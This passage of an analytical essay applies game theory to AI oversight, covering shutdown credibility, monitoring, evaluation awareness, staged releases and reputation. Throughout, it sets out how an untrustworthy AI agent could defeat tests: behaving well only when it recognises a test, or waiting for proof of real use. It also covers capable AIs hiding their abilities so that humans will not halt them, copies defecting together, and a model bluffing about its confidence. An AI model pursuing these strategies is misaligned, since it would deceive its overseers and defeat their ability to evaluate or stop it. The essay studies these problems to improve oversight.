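Under some further conditions on how each side values the future, the firm checks less as it becomes more confident that the agent is honest, and the agent deceives less as it becomes more confident that the firm is vigilant. The firm checks over a wider range of beliefs when the agent is more tempted to deceive, and over a narrower range when checking costs more. Lukyanov suggests that tax audits and financial supervision follow this pattern, with inspections tapering off after a run of clean findings.

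For a special case, he gives a formula for how often the firm must check to keep the agent indifferent between honesty and deception. If the agent values next month at δ times this month, the firm must check in a fraction (1 − δ)/δ of months, which is 25% when δ is 0.8 and about 5% when it is 0.95. A more patient agent has more to lose, so fewer checks deter it. The formula is best treated as a minimum, because it assumes that an agent that passes a check can expect the full gain from deception every month from then on, which is the most it could hope for. If the agent expects only half as much, the firm must check twice as often.

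Tapering the checks is reasonable for a firm that has correctly judged its agent to be honest, since checks on honest agents are wasted. But under the second assumption, the firm changes its belief about the agent only when it checks. A firm that stops checking because it trusts the agent therefore gets no evidence that could correct a mistaken belief.

He predicts that terminations should cluster after a burst of inspections, because more checks catch more of the deception that was already going on. So if the record of AI incidents shows that a firm shut down several agents in the month after an audit, deception may have been just as common in earlier months, when the firm was checking less.

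He also finds that the firm can get this deterrence without ending the relationship. A fixed period of compulsory checks after a detected deception can produce the same behaviour from both sides. A firm that depends on its agent may lose less from this probation than from shutdown, though it must still be willing to pay for the checks.

### A population of users who stop looking

*Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a whole population of AI users and developers rather than one firm. It defines trust as a behaviour, monitoring less often, whereas the shutdown game treats trust as a belief. Developers offer either safe AI, which costs them more, or unsafe AI, for which they may pay a penalty. Users and developers interact for ten rounds at a time. The threat is again exit, since a user who notices that the AI is unsafe can stop using it, with no cost for leaving.

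Each user follows one of five strategies. The first is to always use the AI, and the second is to never use it. Users with the third strategy start by using the AI, check it every round, and stop if it turns out to be unsafe. Those with the fourth do the same until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Those with the fifth reduce their checks in the same way, but after three unsafe rounds in a row, once they have stopped using the AI. Users copy others who are doing well, so strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

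As long as developers behave, users who never check the AI do best and others copy them, so vigilance declines. With the numbers that Bashir and colleagues use, safe AI is worth 4 a round to a user. If each check reduces that by 0.5, a user who always checks gets 3.5, one who eases off after three good rounds gets about 3.76, and one who never checks gets the full 4.

The developer earns 3.5 a round from any of these users by being safe. If it is unsafe, it earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, after a penalty of 0.1, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. If everyone tries the product, being unsafe earns the developer more once about 89% of users have stopped checking. Until then, the users who still check give the developer a reason to be safe, which protects everyone else and gives each user a reason to leave the checking to others.

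The outcome depends on the cost of checking. When the cost is low, enough users keep checking that developers become safe and stay safe. At a cost of 0.5, the simulated population cycles: developers act safely, users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1, users who never check dominate at first. Developers exploit them, and almost all users then stop using AI, while developers remain unsafe.

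The analysis finds three simple states in which a population can settle:

| Long-run state | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe AI that nobody uses | Unsafe AI harms its users |
| Unsafe AI that everybody uses | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Safe AI that everybody uses | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

In the third state, users don't need to check at all, because the penalty alone deters unsafe products. This requires someone else to find any unsafe product and impose the penalty, which is an assumption of the model. In the simulations just described, the penalty was 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5, so deterrence depended mostly on users' checks.

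Results are more encouraging when users and developers learn by trial and error instead of copying others. In these simulations, developers mostly stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, and the share of safe developers fell sharply only as the cost approached 2. Some users always kept checking because learners keep trying strategies at random. When learners tried new strategies ten times as often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. But when they learned quickly and experimented rarely, every developer was unsafe once the cost reached 1.

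The model leaves out the case that worries the firm most, an untrustworthy agent that behaves for three rounds and defects in the fourth, when a user who has relaxed checks only a quarter of the time. Each developer in the model is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so three safe rounds prove that the other seven will be safe. Relaxing after a good start would do worse against agents that can switch than it does in the model. The model also treats all users as alike, lets any user meet any developer, and has no regulator that could choose to ignore violations.

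A single firm puts in the effort of checking the AI and gets the benefit of its own threat, so it has at least some reason to keep checking. When one developer has many customers, each can rely on the others to notice problems. As the collapse shows, their threat to leave can then stop being credible while every customer still believes that somebody is checking.

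## Can testing or a gradual release make the threat stronger?

The threat of shutdown applies only after deployment, when stopping already means a loss for the firm. Before deployment, rejecting an agent is worth 0 to the firm, while deploying one it knows to be untrustworthy is worth −6. So even a firm with an exit value of −8, which would never shut down an agent in use, can credibly threaten to reject one that fails a test. But it is hard to find a test that an untrustworthy agent might fail.

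### Tests that an AI can recognise

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, then uses it for 10,000 jobs only if the tests turn up no security holes in its code. There is an even chance that the assistant is untrustworthy and wants to put such holes in the code it writes for real jobs.

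If untrustworthy assistants left security holes at random in 1% of their work, 1,000 clean tests would cut the odds that an assistant is untrustworthy from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But an untrustworthy assistant that can recognise the tests will write secure code in all of them and leave a hole in every real job, so the odds stay even however many tests the company runs. The results show that the assistant can write secure code, but not that it will do so on real jobs. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode.

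### Tests that an AI cannot recognise

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what changes if the AI can't tell a test from real use. A developer can restore an AI to the same state before every run, so that it remembers no earlier ones. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. If the tests also look exactly like real use, the AI has to choose one probability of behaving well, *x*, for every run, so it can no longer behave well in the tests and badly afterwards.

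In the model, an untrustworthy AI gets *R* from misbehaving in real use, −1 from behaving well there, and 0 if the overseer never deploys it. Tests matter to it only because they decide whether it reaches real use. If the overseer demands good behaviour in all *N* tests, the AI's expected payoff is

x^N [R(1 − x) − x]

An AI that always misbehaves never reaches real use, and one that always behaves well gets there only to do what it dislikes. The best choice lies in between:

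x = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Suppose *R* is 9. With one test, the AI behaves well 45% of the time, so it passes 45% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well 82% of the time but has only a 13% chance of passing all of them. With a hundred, the chance of passing them all is about 1 in 100,000. Chen and colleagues call this drop in the pass rate the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect, because an AI that passes all ten tests still behaves well 82% of the time in real use. Both results assume the AI sticks to the plan it would have made beforehand. An AI without memory might have reasons to depart from that plan midway, a well-known puzzle in decision theory.

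The firm's agent is easier to discipline, because it would rather comply and stay in use, worth 5 to it, than never be deployed. Suppose the firm would not shut it down after a breach, so a breach in use is worth 7 to it. If there is a single test that the agent can't tell from real use, an agent that complies with probability *x* has an expected payoff of *x*[5*x* + 7(1 − *x*)], which keeps rising until *x* reaches 1. The agent therefore complies in the test and in its first month of use, although the firm has no credible threat to shut it down. Since every agent passes, the firm still can't tell which are untrustworthy, and the untrustworthy ones will still misbehave in the last period.

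In Chen and colleagues' model, where the AI acts only once in real use, the overseer can achieve this much discipline only by binding herself to her own rule. Suppose good behaviour is worth 2 to her, misbehaviour is worth −1, and *R* is 2. With a binding rule and many tests, she can make an untrustworthy AI behave well almost two thirds of the time, so deploying it is worth about 1. But then it is worth deploying even after it fails a test. She will therefore deploy it if she is free to change her mind, and an AI that expects this has no reason to behave.

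Without a binding rule, the AI behaves well only a third of the time, so it is worth 0 to the overseer. She does only as well as she would if she could identify and reject every untrustworthy AI. The firm avoids this problem because its agent will misbehave in the last period anyway, which gives the firm a reason to reject any agent that fails.

An overseer who can't erase the AI's memory could instead keep the number of tests secret. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 9 at random and deploys the AI after that many good results. An untrustworthy AI does best by misbehaving at the first opportunity, which is a test nine times out of ten. But if she draws 0, she has to deploy the AI untested, knowing that an untrustworthy one will misbehave at once. If she distrusts the AI, she would rather abandon the plan. Chen and colleagues prove that unless she can commit to a plan, tests of an AI that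 remembers them have no value to her, so she can only deploy or reject it based on her prior trust.

### Waiting for proof that the situation is real

Tests never copy real use perfectly, but Chen and colleagues show that screening still works if every clue an AI might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. To gain anything from being in use, the AI must misbehave after at least one of those clues, and with enough tests that clue will come up.

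Kovařík and colleagues describe what happens when the condition fails. Suppose that in real use the firm's agent usually sees a bank confirmation that no tester could forge. If the agent doesn't see one, it is probably in a test, so it complies. It breaks the rules only when a confirmation appears, which never happens in a test, so adding more tests makes no difference.

Now suppose instead that many tests are recognizable as tests, while real use has no distinguishing feature. An agent that sees no sign of a test will infer that it is probably in real use, and misbehave. This agent can be caught, because some tests also show no such sign. The number of tests that look artificial therefore matters less than whether real use contains something that no test can reproduce.

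Perfect tests protect the coding company fairly well. Suppose an untrustworthy assistant gains nothing from honest work in real use. Its best plan is to leave a hole in about 1 job in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it leaves about 10 holes in the 10,000 real jobs. An assistant that recognised the tests would leave a hole in all 10,000. These figures assume that the company notices every hole. If the assistant can do harm that looks like honest work, it will do that harm in both the tests and real use, and still pass.

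### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures it in two ways. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or answers, that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well the model can tell records of tests from records of real use when asked.

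Developers report both kinds of evidence in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed it considering that it might be in a test.

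Other developers' models may well be similar. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is far from certainty, but it shows that the models' internal activity contains some information about whether a prompt is a test. It doesn't measure how much the models use that information.

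Some evaluators have stopped trusting their results. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime, because the model's output often identified the scenario as a test. Anthropic suspected that the model recognized tests even when its output didn't mention them (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

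More realistic tests help. UK AISI adapted a testing tool to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models suspected a test substantially less often than in the tool's standard version. In a summary of the case study, UK AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could tell tests from real use when asked, but no model it tried could reliably tell the simulation's records from real ones.

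These figures are hard to compare. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that about 11% of the variation in measured awareness came from which model had produced the examples of real use, enough to change how models ranked. A question that revealed one model's awareness could also leave another model's answers close to chance.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic saw only modest effects of such recognition on Sonnet 5's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. These results are good evidence against the possibility that an agent misbehaves whenever it sees no sign of a test. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that it waits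 to misbehave until it has proof that it is in real use, because such an agent would behave equally well in tests it recognised and tests it didn't.

### When capable AIs fail on purpose

Trustworthy AIs may also have a reason to distort their results, as in Mohseni's case, where capable AIs do badly on purpose so that humans won't halt them. His result also assumes that capability and trustworthiness are independent.

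For example, suppose that continuing with a capable AI is worth 10 to humans if it is trustworthy and −20 if it isn't. If 60% of capable AIs are trustworthy, the average is −2, so humans would halt an AI that showed its ability. Continuing with a less capable AI is worth 5 to humans. Suppose also that evaluators catch half of the capable AIs that hide their ability, that continuing is worth 5 to an AI, and that an AI loses 1 by hiding, whether or not it is caught. A capable AI gets 0 if it shows its ability and 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 if it hides it, so both trustworthy and untrustworthy ones hide. Humans keep every AI that appears weak as long as fewer than about 83% of all AIs are capable. Above that level, the hidden capable AIs would bring the average value of the AIs that appear weak below zero, and no equilibrium exists in which everyone follows a fixed plan.

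Mohseni proves that under these conditions every pure-strategy equilibrium has this form. Better detection would change that, because untrustworthy AIs would stop hiding first. With these numbers, they no longer gain from hiding once evaluators catch more than 80% of attempts. A trustworthy AI also cares about what humans would lose by halting it. If it counts half of the humans' 10 as its own gain, it gains from hiding until evaluators catch 90%. Between those two rates only trustworthy AIs hide, so hiding is a sign of trustworthiness. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since this gives every capable AI a reason to hide.

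### How a weak test can increase misconduct

Suppose the firm has an imperfect test. A trustworthy agent always passes, and an untrustworthy one passes with probability 0.5, perhaps because it recognises the test half the time. The firm rejects any agent that fails. Out of 100 agents, all 60 trustworthy ones and 20 of the 40 untrustworthy ones pass, so the firm's trust in an agent that passes rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

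If the firm sees every breach, the test can only help. But if it sees only good and bad months, its higher trust in agents that pass the test leads more of the remaining untrustworthy ones to defect. Under the noisy game's formula, the share of untrustworthy agents that defect rises from 23% to 53%. Misconduct among deployed agents rises from 9.3% to 13.3%, even though the test screens out half of the untrustworthy agents.

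| Test | Trust after a pass | Agents deployed, out of 100 tested | Breaches per 100 deployed | Breaches per 100 tested | Value to the firm per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 100 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 360 |
| Half of untrustworthy agents pass | 0.75 | 80 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 480 |
| One in ten passes | 0.94 | 64 | 6.25 | 4.0 | 576 |

With the better test, trust is so high that the overseer never shuts an agent down after one bad month. All the untrustworthy agents that pass the test therefore defect, but there are only 4 of them. A test must stop about 77% of untrustworthy agents to reduce the total number of breaches, and about 85% to bring the misconduct rate among deployed agents below its original 9.3%.

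The firm may still have reason to run the weak test. The last column shows the firm's expected payoff after it decides whether to keep the AI or shut it down, excluding the first month's work, the damage from that month's breaches and the cost of testing. By that measure, the weak test gains the firm 120. It also leads to about 1.3 more breaches, each of which would have to cost the firm 90 to cancel the gain. But people outside the firm who are harmed by the breaches get none of that 120, and they could reasonably object to the test.

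The larger danger is that the firm overrates the test. Suppose it believes that only one in ten untrustworthy agents passes, when half do. Its trust in an agent that passes is then 0.94 instead of 0.75, and it excuses every agent's first bad month. If the agents know this, the 20 untrustworthy ones, a quarter of those deployed, all defect.

Testing strengthens the threat when trust starts out too low. When trust is 0.1 and breaches are visible, only a third of untrustworthy agents comply without a test, because the firm is reluctant to keep even an agent that behaves well. The same weak test raises trust to 0.18, and two thirds of the untrustworthy agents that pass comply. If the test stops more than two thirds of untrustworthy agents, trust rises above the shutdown threshold of 0.25. The firm then keeps every agent that behaves well, so all the untrustworthy agents that pass comply.

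### Learning only from the work it hands over

A firm can also learn about an agent by using it, but what it learns depends on which jobs it gives the agent. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. It may be honest, or it may care only about its fees. The user sees how well the agent does on a task only if she hands it over.

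Agents can't all report honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. In equilibrium, an agent that cares about future fees and could lose them after a single failure bluffs just often enough that a failure after a confident report makes her doubt it. The more she trusts it, the more it bluffs, as with the untrustworthy agents in the noisy game. Making the agent more patient changes how often she forgives a failure, but not how often it bluffs.

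Conversely, an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that the user does the task herself and never sees the failure. A firm that lets its agent choose which payments to handle in a trial may therefore get a clean record that is weak evidence of how the agent would handle the others. The firm would learn more by choosing the payments itself.

Arghal and colleagues had a language model play the agent against a simulated user and told it its true odds of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the game's incentives roughly doubled its overconfidence, from about 10 percentage points to 19. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 87% when researchers asked for its confidence outside the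 game.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation is safe. It expected the user to accept a confident report about two thirds of the time, though she always would. It also acted as if one failure could end her trust in it, even in cases where that wouldn't happen. So the prospect of losing its work made the model bluff somewhat less even where the user would have kept it on. The result comes from one model in an artificial game, but it suggests that an AI can overestimate how likely an overseer is to carry out a threat.

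### Approval, withdrawal and beta tests

Regulators of drugs and aircraft must also decide how much to learn before approval and how much afterwards. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model this choice using a belief about the product that changes as evidence arrives. In their model, testing before approval costs money but exposes nobody to harm, while use after approval provides free evidence but lets a bad product do damage for as long as it stays in use.

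The best policy has three thresholds for the planner's belief that the product is good. The planner approves the product when the belief rises to the highest threshold, withdraws it if the belief later falls to the middle one, and stops testing an unapproved product only if the belief falls to the lowest. The planner may therefore keep testing an unapproved product at a level of doubt that would lead it to withdraw an approved one. The firm has a similar gap between its thresholds for deploying an agent and for shutting one down, but that gap comes from the cost of stopping. In this model withdrawal is free, and the gap comes from the value of waiting for more evidence.

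The prospect of withdrawal also affects how long a developer tests. A developer that starts with stronger evidence is further from the point at which the regulator would withdraw its product, so it can expect more time on the market. Henry and colleagues show that if testing is cheap enough, this makes developers enter the market later than they would under a liability rule that leads to withdrawal at the same point. So a credible threat to withdraw an AI could get its developer to test it more thoroughly, even if the threat has no effect on the AI itself.

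Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, calculate how many people should use a new AI in a beta test, a limited release to find problems. A larger test is more likely to reveal problems, but each additional user adds to the expected harm. Suppose that an AI has 1,000 possible users, that a test on 200 of them is certain to be informative, and that testing on a quarter as many people halves the chance of an informative result. If the expected benefit of an informed decision, per possible user, is a fifth of the expected net harm per test user, the best test has 50 users and a 50% chance of being informative. If the benefit is twice as large, the best test has 200 users.

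Developers choose larger tests than society would want, because they ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be more optimistic. A tax could correct this only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator choose the size of the test and then either approve the AI or order its withdrawal. The policy resembles the "regulatory sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator set up in 2015 and more than 50 others have since copied.

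In both models, the thing being tested doesn't react to the test. A harmful drug has the same side effects before and after approval. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that withdrawal after the first stage ends the harm completely. If the AI can anticipate a wider release, or if people come to depend on it during the test, a small release is less useful than it is in these models.

### Small releases and patient agents

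Suppose the firm can hand over its payments gradually. While the agent handles only a few, the remaining clerks can easily take them back, but each further increase in the agent's share adds more to the cost of stopping it. Suppose stopping costs 8 times the square of the agent's share, which is 0.08 at a tenth of the payments, 2 at half and 8 at full release, while keeping an untrustworthy agent costs 6 times its share. At full release, the firm would rather keep an agent it knows is untrustworthy, at a cost of 6, than stop it at a cost of 8. At a tenth, stopping costs 0.08 and keeping costs 0.6, so the threat is credible.

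A small release helps here only because the cost of stopping rises faster than the harm as the share grows. If stopping cost 8 times the share, rather than 8 times its square, it would cost 0.8 at a share of one tenth, still more than the 0.6 from keeping the offender. The firm could refuse to expand the agent's role, but it would have no reason to end the trial.

Even when the threat is credible during the trial, an untrustworthy agent can wait. A breach during the trial, at a tenth of the scale, gains it 0.2. After full release, when the firm will no longer stop it, it can gain 2 from a breach and 5 from staying in use. It will therefore wait unless it thinks the chance of a full release is below about 3%. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Hewlett-Packard's printers, which accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing. A later update made the printers reject those cartridges,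 but only after several months, which made the change harder to detect. So a trial will expose only agents that are careless, impatient or bad at the job.

The firm can avoid this by never completing the release. With these numbers, the threat stays credible until the agent handles three quarters of the payments. At 70%, stopping costs 3.92, less than the 4.2 cost of keeping a known offender. If the firm stays at 70% permanently and the agent knows this, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so it complies. The average value of keeping the agent falls from 3.6 to 2.52, which is worth accepting if a breach at full release would do more than 2.7 of damage. A firm facing that much damage would not want to expand later either, so the agent has reason to believe the limit will last.

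Expanding in a way that the agent can't see also makes waiting harder. Suppose a developer supplies an agent to 20 firms and later to 2,000, with the same limits everywhere. Each copy sees only one firm's accounts at either stage, so it can't tell the stages apart, and real use at the first 20 firms also serves as a test. By contrast, if the firm raises its agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $1 million, the agent sees the change and knows that its chance has come.

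An agent that values staying in use as much as the firm's agent does would comply throughout. The worst kind of agent gains nothing from honest work and counts the breaches of all its copies as its own gain. By the same reasoning as in the coding example, it would break the rules in about 1 firm in 21. The developer would have a 62% chance of catching it among the first 20 firms, and if it got through, about 95 of the 2,000 firms would suffer a breach. This works only if the copies don't find out which stage of the release they are in, but an agent with web access could look up how many customers its developer has.

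## Can an overseer commit to shutting down, or earn a name for doing it?

An overseer who never gives the agent more than 70% of the payments keeps her threat credible, but she gives up part of what the agent could do. To use the agent fully, she needs some other reason to carry out a shutdown that hurts her. She might do it to show later agents that she follows through on her threats, or she might bind herself beforehand so that she has little choice.

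### Firm and soft overseers

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how much the overseer would lose from a shutdown. In practice it may know little about her contracts, her staff or her resolve. An overseer is *firm* if she would rather shut down a proven offender than keep it, and *soft* if she would rather keep it. A company with an exit value of −2 is firm, because keeping an offender is worth −6. If the company has let its payments clerks go and its exit value has dropped to −8, it is soft. The agent knows only that its overseer is firm with probability *h*.

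An untrustworthy agent still gets *g* = 2 from a breach and *v* = 5 from staying in use, so it complies if the chance of shutdown, *h*, is at least *g*/*v* = 0.4. Soft overseers then get good behaviour that they could not get if the agent knew they were soft. If *h* is lower, even firm overseers suffer breaches.

So a soft overseer gains if agents believe she is firm. With a single agent, she can do nothing to create that belief, because she decides only after the breach, when there is no other agent for her decision to influence.

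### A series of agents that can see what happened

Suppose the company will deploy several agents one after another. Each is tempted, and each knows how the company responded to earlier breaches. If a soft company keeps an offender, it reveals that it is soft, and every later agent will defect. If it shuts the offender down, it loses 2, but later agents may still think it is firm. Kreps and Wilson used this reasoning to restore the credibility of the chain store's threat, and their solution applies here with *g*/*v* in place of the competitor's gain from entering.

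The last agent complies if *h* is at least 0.4. When two agents are left and the first one defects, a soft company shuts it down just often enough that a shutdown raises *h* to exactly 0.4. If it always did so, the last agent would learn nothing from a shutdown, *h* would not change, and the company would lose 2 for no effect. If it never did, a shutdown would prove that the company was firm, and a soft company would accept a loss of 2 for that. Under this strategy, by Bayes' rule, the total chance of a shutdown, from firm and soft companies together, is *h*/0.4. The first agent complies if this chance is at least 0.4, which requires *h* to be at least 0.16. Repeating the step for a third agent gives 0.064. In general, with *n* agents still to come, the company needs a reputation of at least (*g*/*v*)^*n*.

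| Agents still to come, including this one | Reputation needed | Chance that a breach leads to shutdown if *h* = 0.1 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10% | Defects |
| 2 | 0.16 | 25% | Defects |
| 3 | 0.064 | 62.5% | Complies |
| 4 | 0.026 | 100% | Complies |
| 5 | 0.010 | 100% | Complies |

Suppose 100 companies, 10 of them firm, each have two agents left, and the first agent defects. All 10 firm companies shut it down, and so do 15 of the 90 soft ones. Of the 25 companies that shut it down, 10 are firm, and this share of 0.4 is what makes the last agent indifferent between complying and defecting. If a defection does 5 units of harm, the last agent complies 40% of the time, which is just enough to make a soft company willing to shut down the first agent at a loss of 2. The other 75 companies keep the first agent, and their last agent, which now knows they are soft,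 defects too.

Earlier in the series, when eight agents are still to come, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company is firm is enough to make the agents comply. These early agents comply because they can work out what the company would do if they didn't, so it has no shutdowns on its record and its reputation stays at one in a thousand. A long history of well-behaved agents and no shutdowns therefore doesn't show whether a company is soft or firm.

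The effect also stops near the end of the series, when a soft company has too little left to protect. Agents know this and begin to breach. A regulator whose powers lapse next year is in this position, and so is a company that everyone expects to sell the business. An endless series has no last agent to reason back from, and Milgrom and Roberts show that the threat can then be credible even if agents know the overseer's type. But they also find many other equilibria, so an endless series does not guarantee deterrence.

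### What the effect requires

Deterring successors has to be worth more to the soft company than what it loses by a shutdown. The figures in the table hold if preventing one breach is enough to outweigh that loss, which here requires a breach to do more than 2 of harm. If only two agents in five are tempted and the company can't tell which, a breach has to do more than 5, because the company weighs the average harm across all agents, tempted or not. Kreps and Wilson add that even when deterring a single successor is not worth a shutdown, agents early in a long series still comply, because the company is protecting itself against many breaches.

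An impatient company may not care enough about later agents to carry out its threat. With a harm of 5 and a shutdown cost of 2, it won't shut down the agent at the first breach if it values the next agent's conduct at less than about 29% of the present one's. Its reputation then deters no agent unless *h* was above 0.4 from the start.

Some agents may be impossible to deter, because they gain more from a breach than they could lose. Each of them forces the company to accept the loss from another shutdown if it wants to keep its reputation. Milgrom and Roberts give a limit on the loss a company would accept from a shutdown when the series is long and one shutdown convinces everyone. Suppose the company values each period at 90% of the one before. If every agent can be deterred, it will accept a loss of up to 9 times the harm from a breach. If one agent in five will commit a breach regardless,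 the limit falls to about 2.6 times.

For reputation to deter the agents, they must also have no better source of information about the company. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public news about the punisher's type, which arrives every period whatever the punisher does. For an AI overseer, this might be a financial report showing how much of its revenue depends on the agent. News tends to expose a soft overseer eventually, so any reputation it builds fades. Dilmé and Kolb prove that a long series of encounters then produces full deterrence only if the punisher loses less than a certain amount by punishing, and that this amount stays finite however patient the punisher is.

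A simplified case shows why patience doesn't help. Suppose there is a one in four chance, after each agent, that the company's softness becomes public. A shutdown today can then protect the company against three more agents on average. If each breach does 5 units of harm, the company will never give up more than 15 units to keep its reputation, even if it cares about the distant future as much as about tomorrow.

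### When the successors are copies

The competitors in the chain-store game are separate businesses, and one competitor's entry gives no information about the next. AI agents, however, are often copies of one model. Suppose the company runs ten copies and one commits a breach. If trustworthy agents never do this, all ten are untrustworthy. A firm company would shut down all ten, so a soft company that shut down only the offender would reveal that it was soft. To appear firm, it has to shut down all ten and lose 20, and then it has no agents left to deter until the next model arrives. The ten copies therefore count as one agent in the number still to come, and a company running a hundred copies of its last model is already at the end of the series.

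The required reputation also depends on the copies' goals. If each copy values only its own continued use, the requirement is 0.4, as before. If each values the others' continued use as its own, a lone breach risks 50 to gain 2, and an *h* of 0.04 is enough to prevent it. But ten copies that defect together risk 50 to gain 20, so the required *h* is again 0.4. Copies with a shared goal are therefore less likely to defect one at a time and more likely to defect all at once.

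If successive models also share a goal, the overseer in effect faces one opponent with many turns. Kreps and Wilson found that this changes nothing so long as she knows what the opponent stands to gain and lose. An early breach would reveal little about her, because a soft overseer would punish it as readily as a firm one. The outcome changes if she doesn't know whether the opponent can be deterred at all. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. As in the game of chicken, a soft overseer keeps shutting models down and deterrable models keep committing breaches, each at a loss, hoping the other will give in first.

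Copies also weaken deterrence that depends on uncertainty about what others know. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a threat can work even if every entrant knows the store is weak, as long as none is sure that the others know. Copies with the same training and information can be fairly sure of what the others know.

### Making a commitment that counts

A company that can't rely on the agent mistaking it for a firm one can try to become firm, by arranging things so that it will want to or have to shut the agent down after a breach. The agent must know about the arrangement. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026) studies this for promises. In its main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and may later default. If she defaults, a court gives her endowment to the lender. If the lender can see that her endowment is 0.75 or more, she can credibly offer 50% and gains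 0.25. If the lender can see that it is only 0.24, she can credibly offer 20% and gains 0.16. If both kinds of borrower exist and the lender can't see their endowments, both gain 0.16.

Li proves that in every equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion, a strong borrower gets no credit for hidden strength, and disclosure helps only if it rules out the weakest type. The result is about a promise made in a single offer, not a threat made to a series of watchful agents. But the overseer also promises to keep an agent that behaves. An inspection that certifies the average company as reliable may not make that promise more credible, whereas one that rules out the worst companies would.

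Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that courts and reputation can enforce commitments about conduct that others can check afterwards, and that this condition is close to necessary for any outside enforcement. Outsiders could therefore hold an overseer to "We will shut down any agent that pays an unapproved account", but not to "We will shut down any untrustworthy agent", because nobody can check an agent's character.

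### Automatic triggers

The simplest way to commit is to use a program that cuts off the agent's access as soon as a particular event appears in the logs, before anyone at the company can think about late payments. But somebody can usually switch the agent back on, so the company must then decide whether to leave it off. The soft company loses 8 if the agent stays off and 6 if it returns, so it will restart the agent if doing so adds a loss of less than 2.

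A trigger therefore deters only if restarting is slow or expensive. A delay helps because, after three weeks without the agent, the company has already suffered much of the loss that restarting at once would have prevented. Requiring a second body to approve the restart helps in the same way as dividing a loan between two banks. The company can also undo the trigger in advance by raising the amount at which it fires, and somebody will do this after a few false alarms.

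### Letting someone else decide

The company can instead give the decision to a person or body that earns nothing from the agent, and whose payoffs then determine the choice after a breach. But this decision-maker also has no reason to keep a good agent. Suppose the decision-maker counts the 6 of harm from an untrustworthy agent but none of the 10 that the company gets from a trustworthy one, and loses nothing by stopping. The shutdown threshold is then (0 + 6)/(0 + 6) = 1, so the decision-maker would stop any agent whose trustworthiness was not certain. An agent that expects this gains nothing by complying, so the company should let the decision-maker act only after a breach.

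The arrangement is weakest where the overseer depends on the company. The company may be the only source of the logs he needs to detect a breach, and it may be able to replace him or cut his budget. Even without pressure from the company, he can become reluctant to shut the AI down if hospitals or wage earners would suffer and he has to answer their calls.

### Legal duties to stop

A legal duty to shut down an offending AI adds a penalty for keeping it running. The soft company prefers keeping an offender by 2, so an expected penalty above 2 makes it firm. If the authorities catch one in ten companies that break the duty, the fine has to be above 20.

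Few laws yet commit an overseer to shutting down an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, but it doesn't specify when anyone must do so. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully settled how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm done by AI. In about 80% of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing means were mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for AI agents. A duty to stop an agent adds little if the company has no way of doing it.

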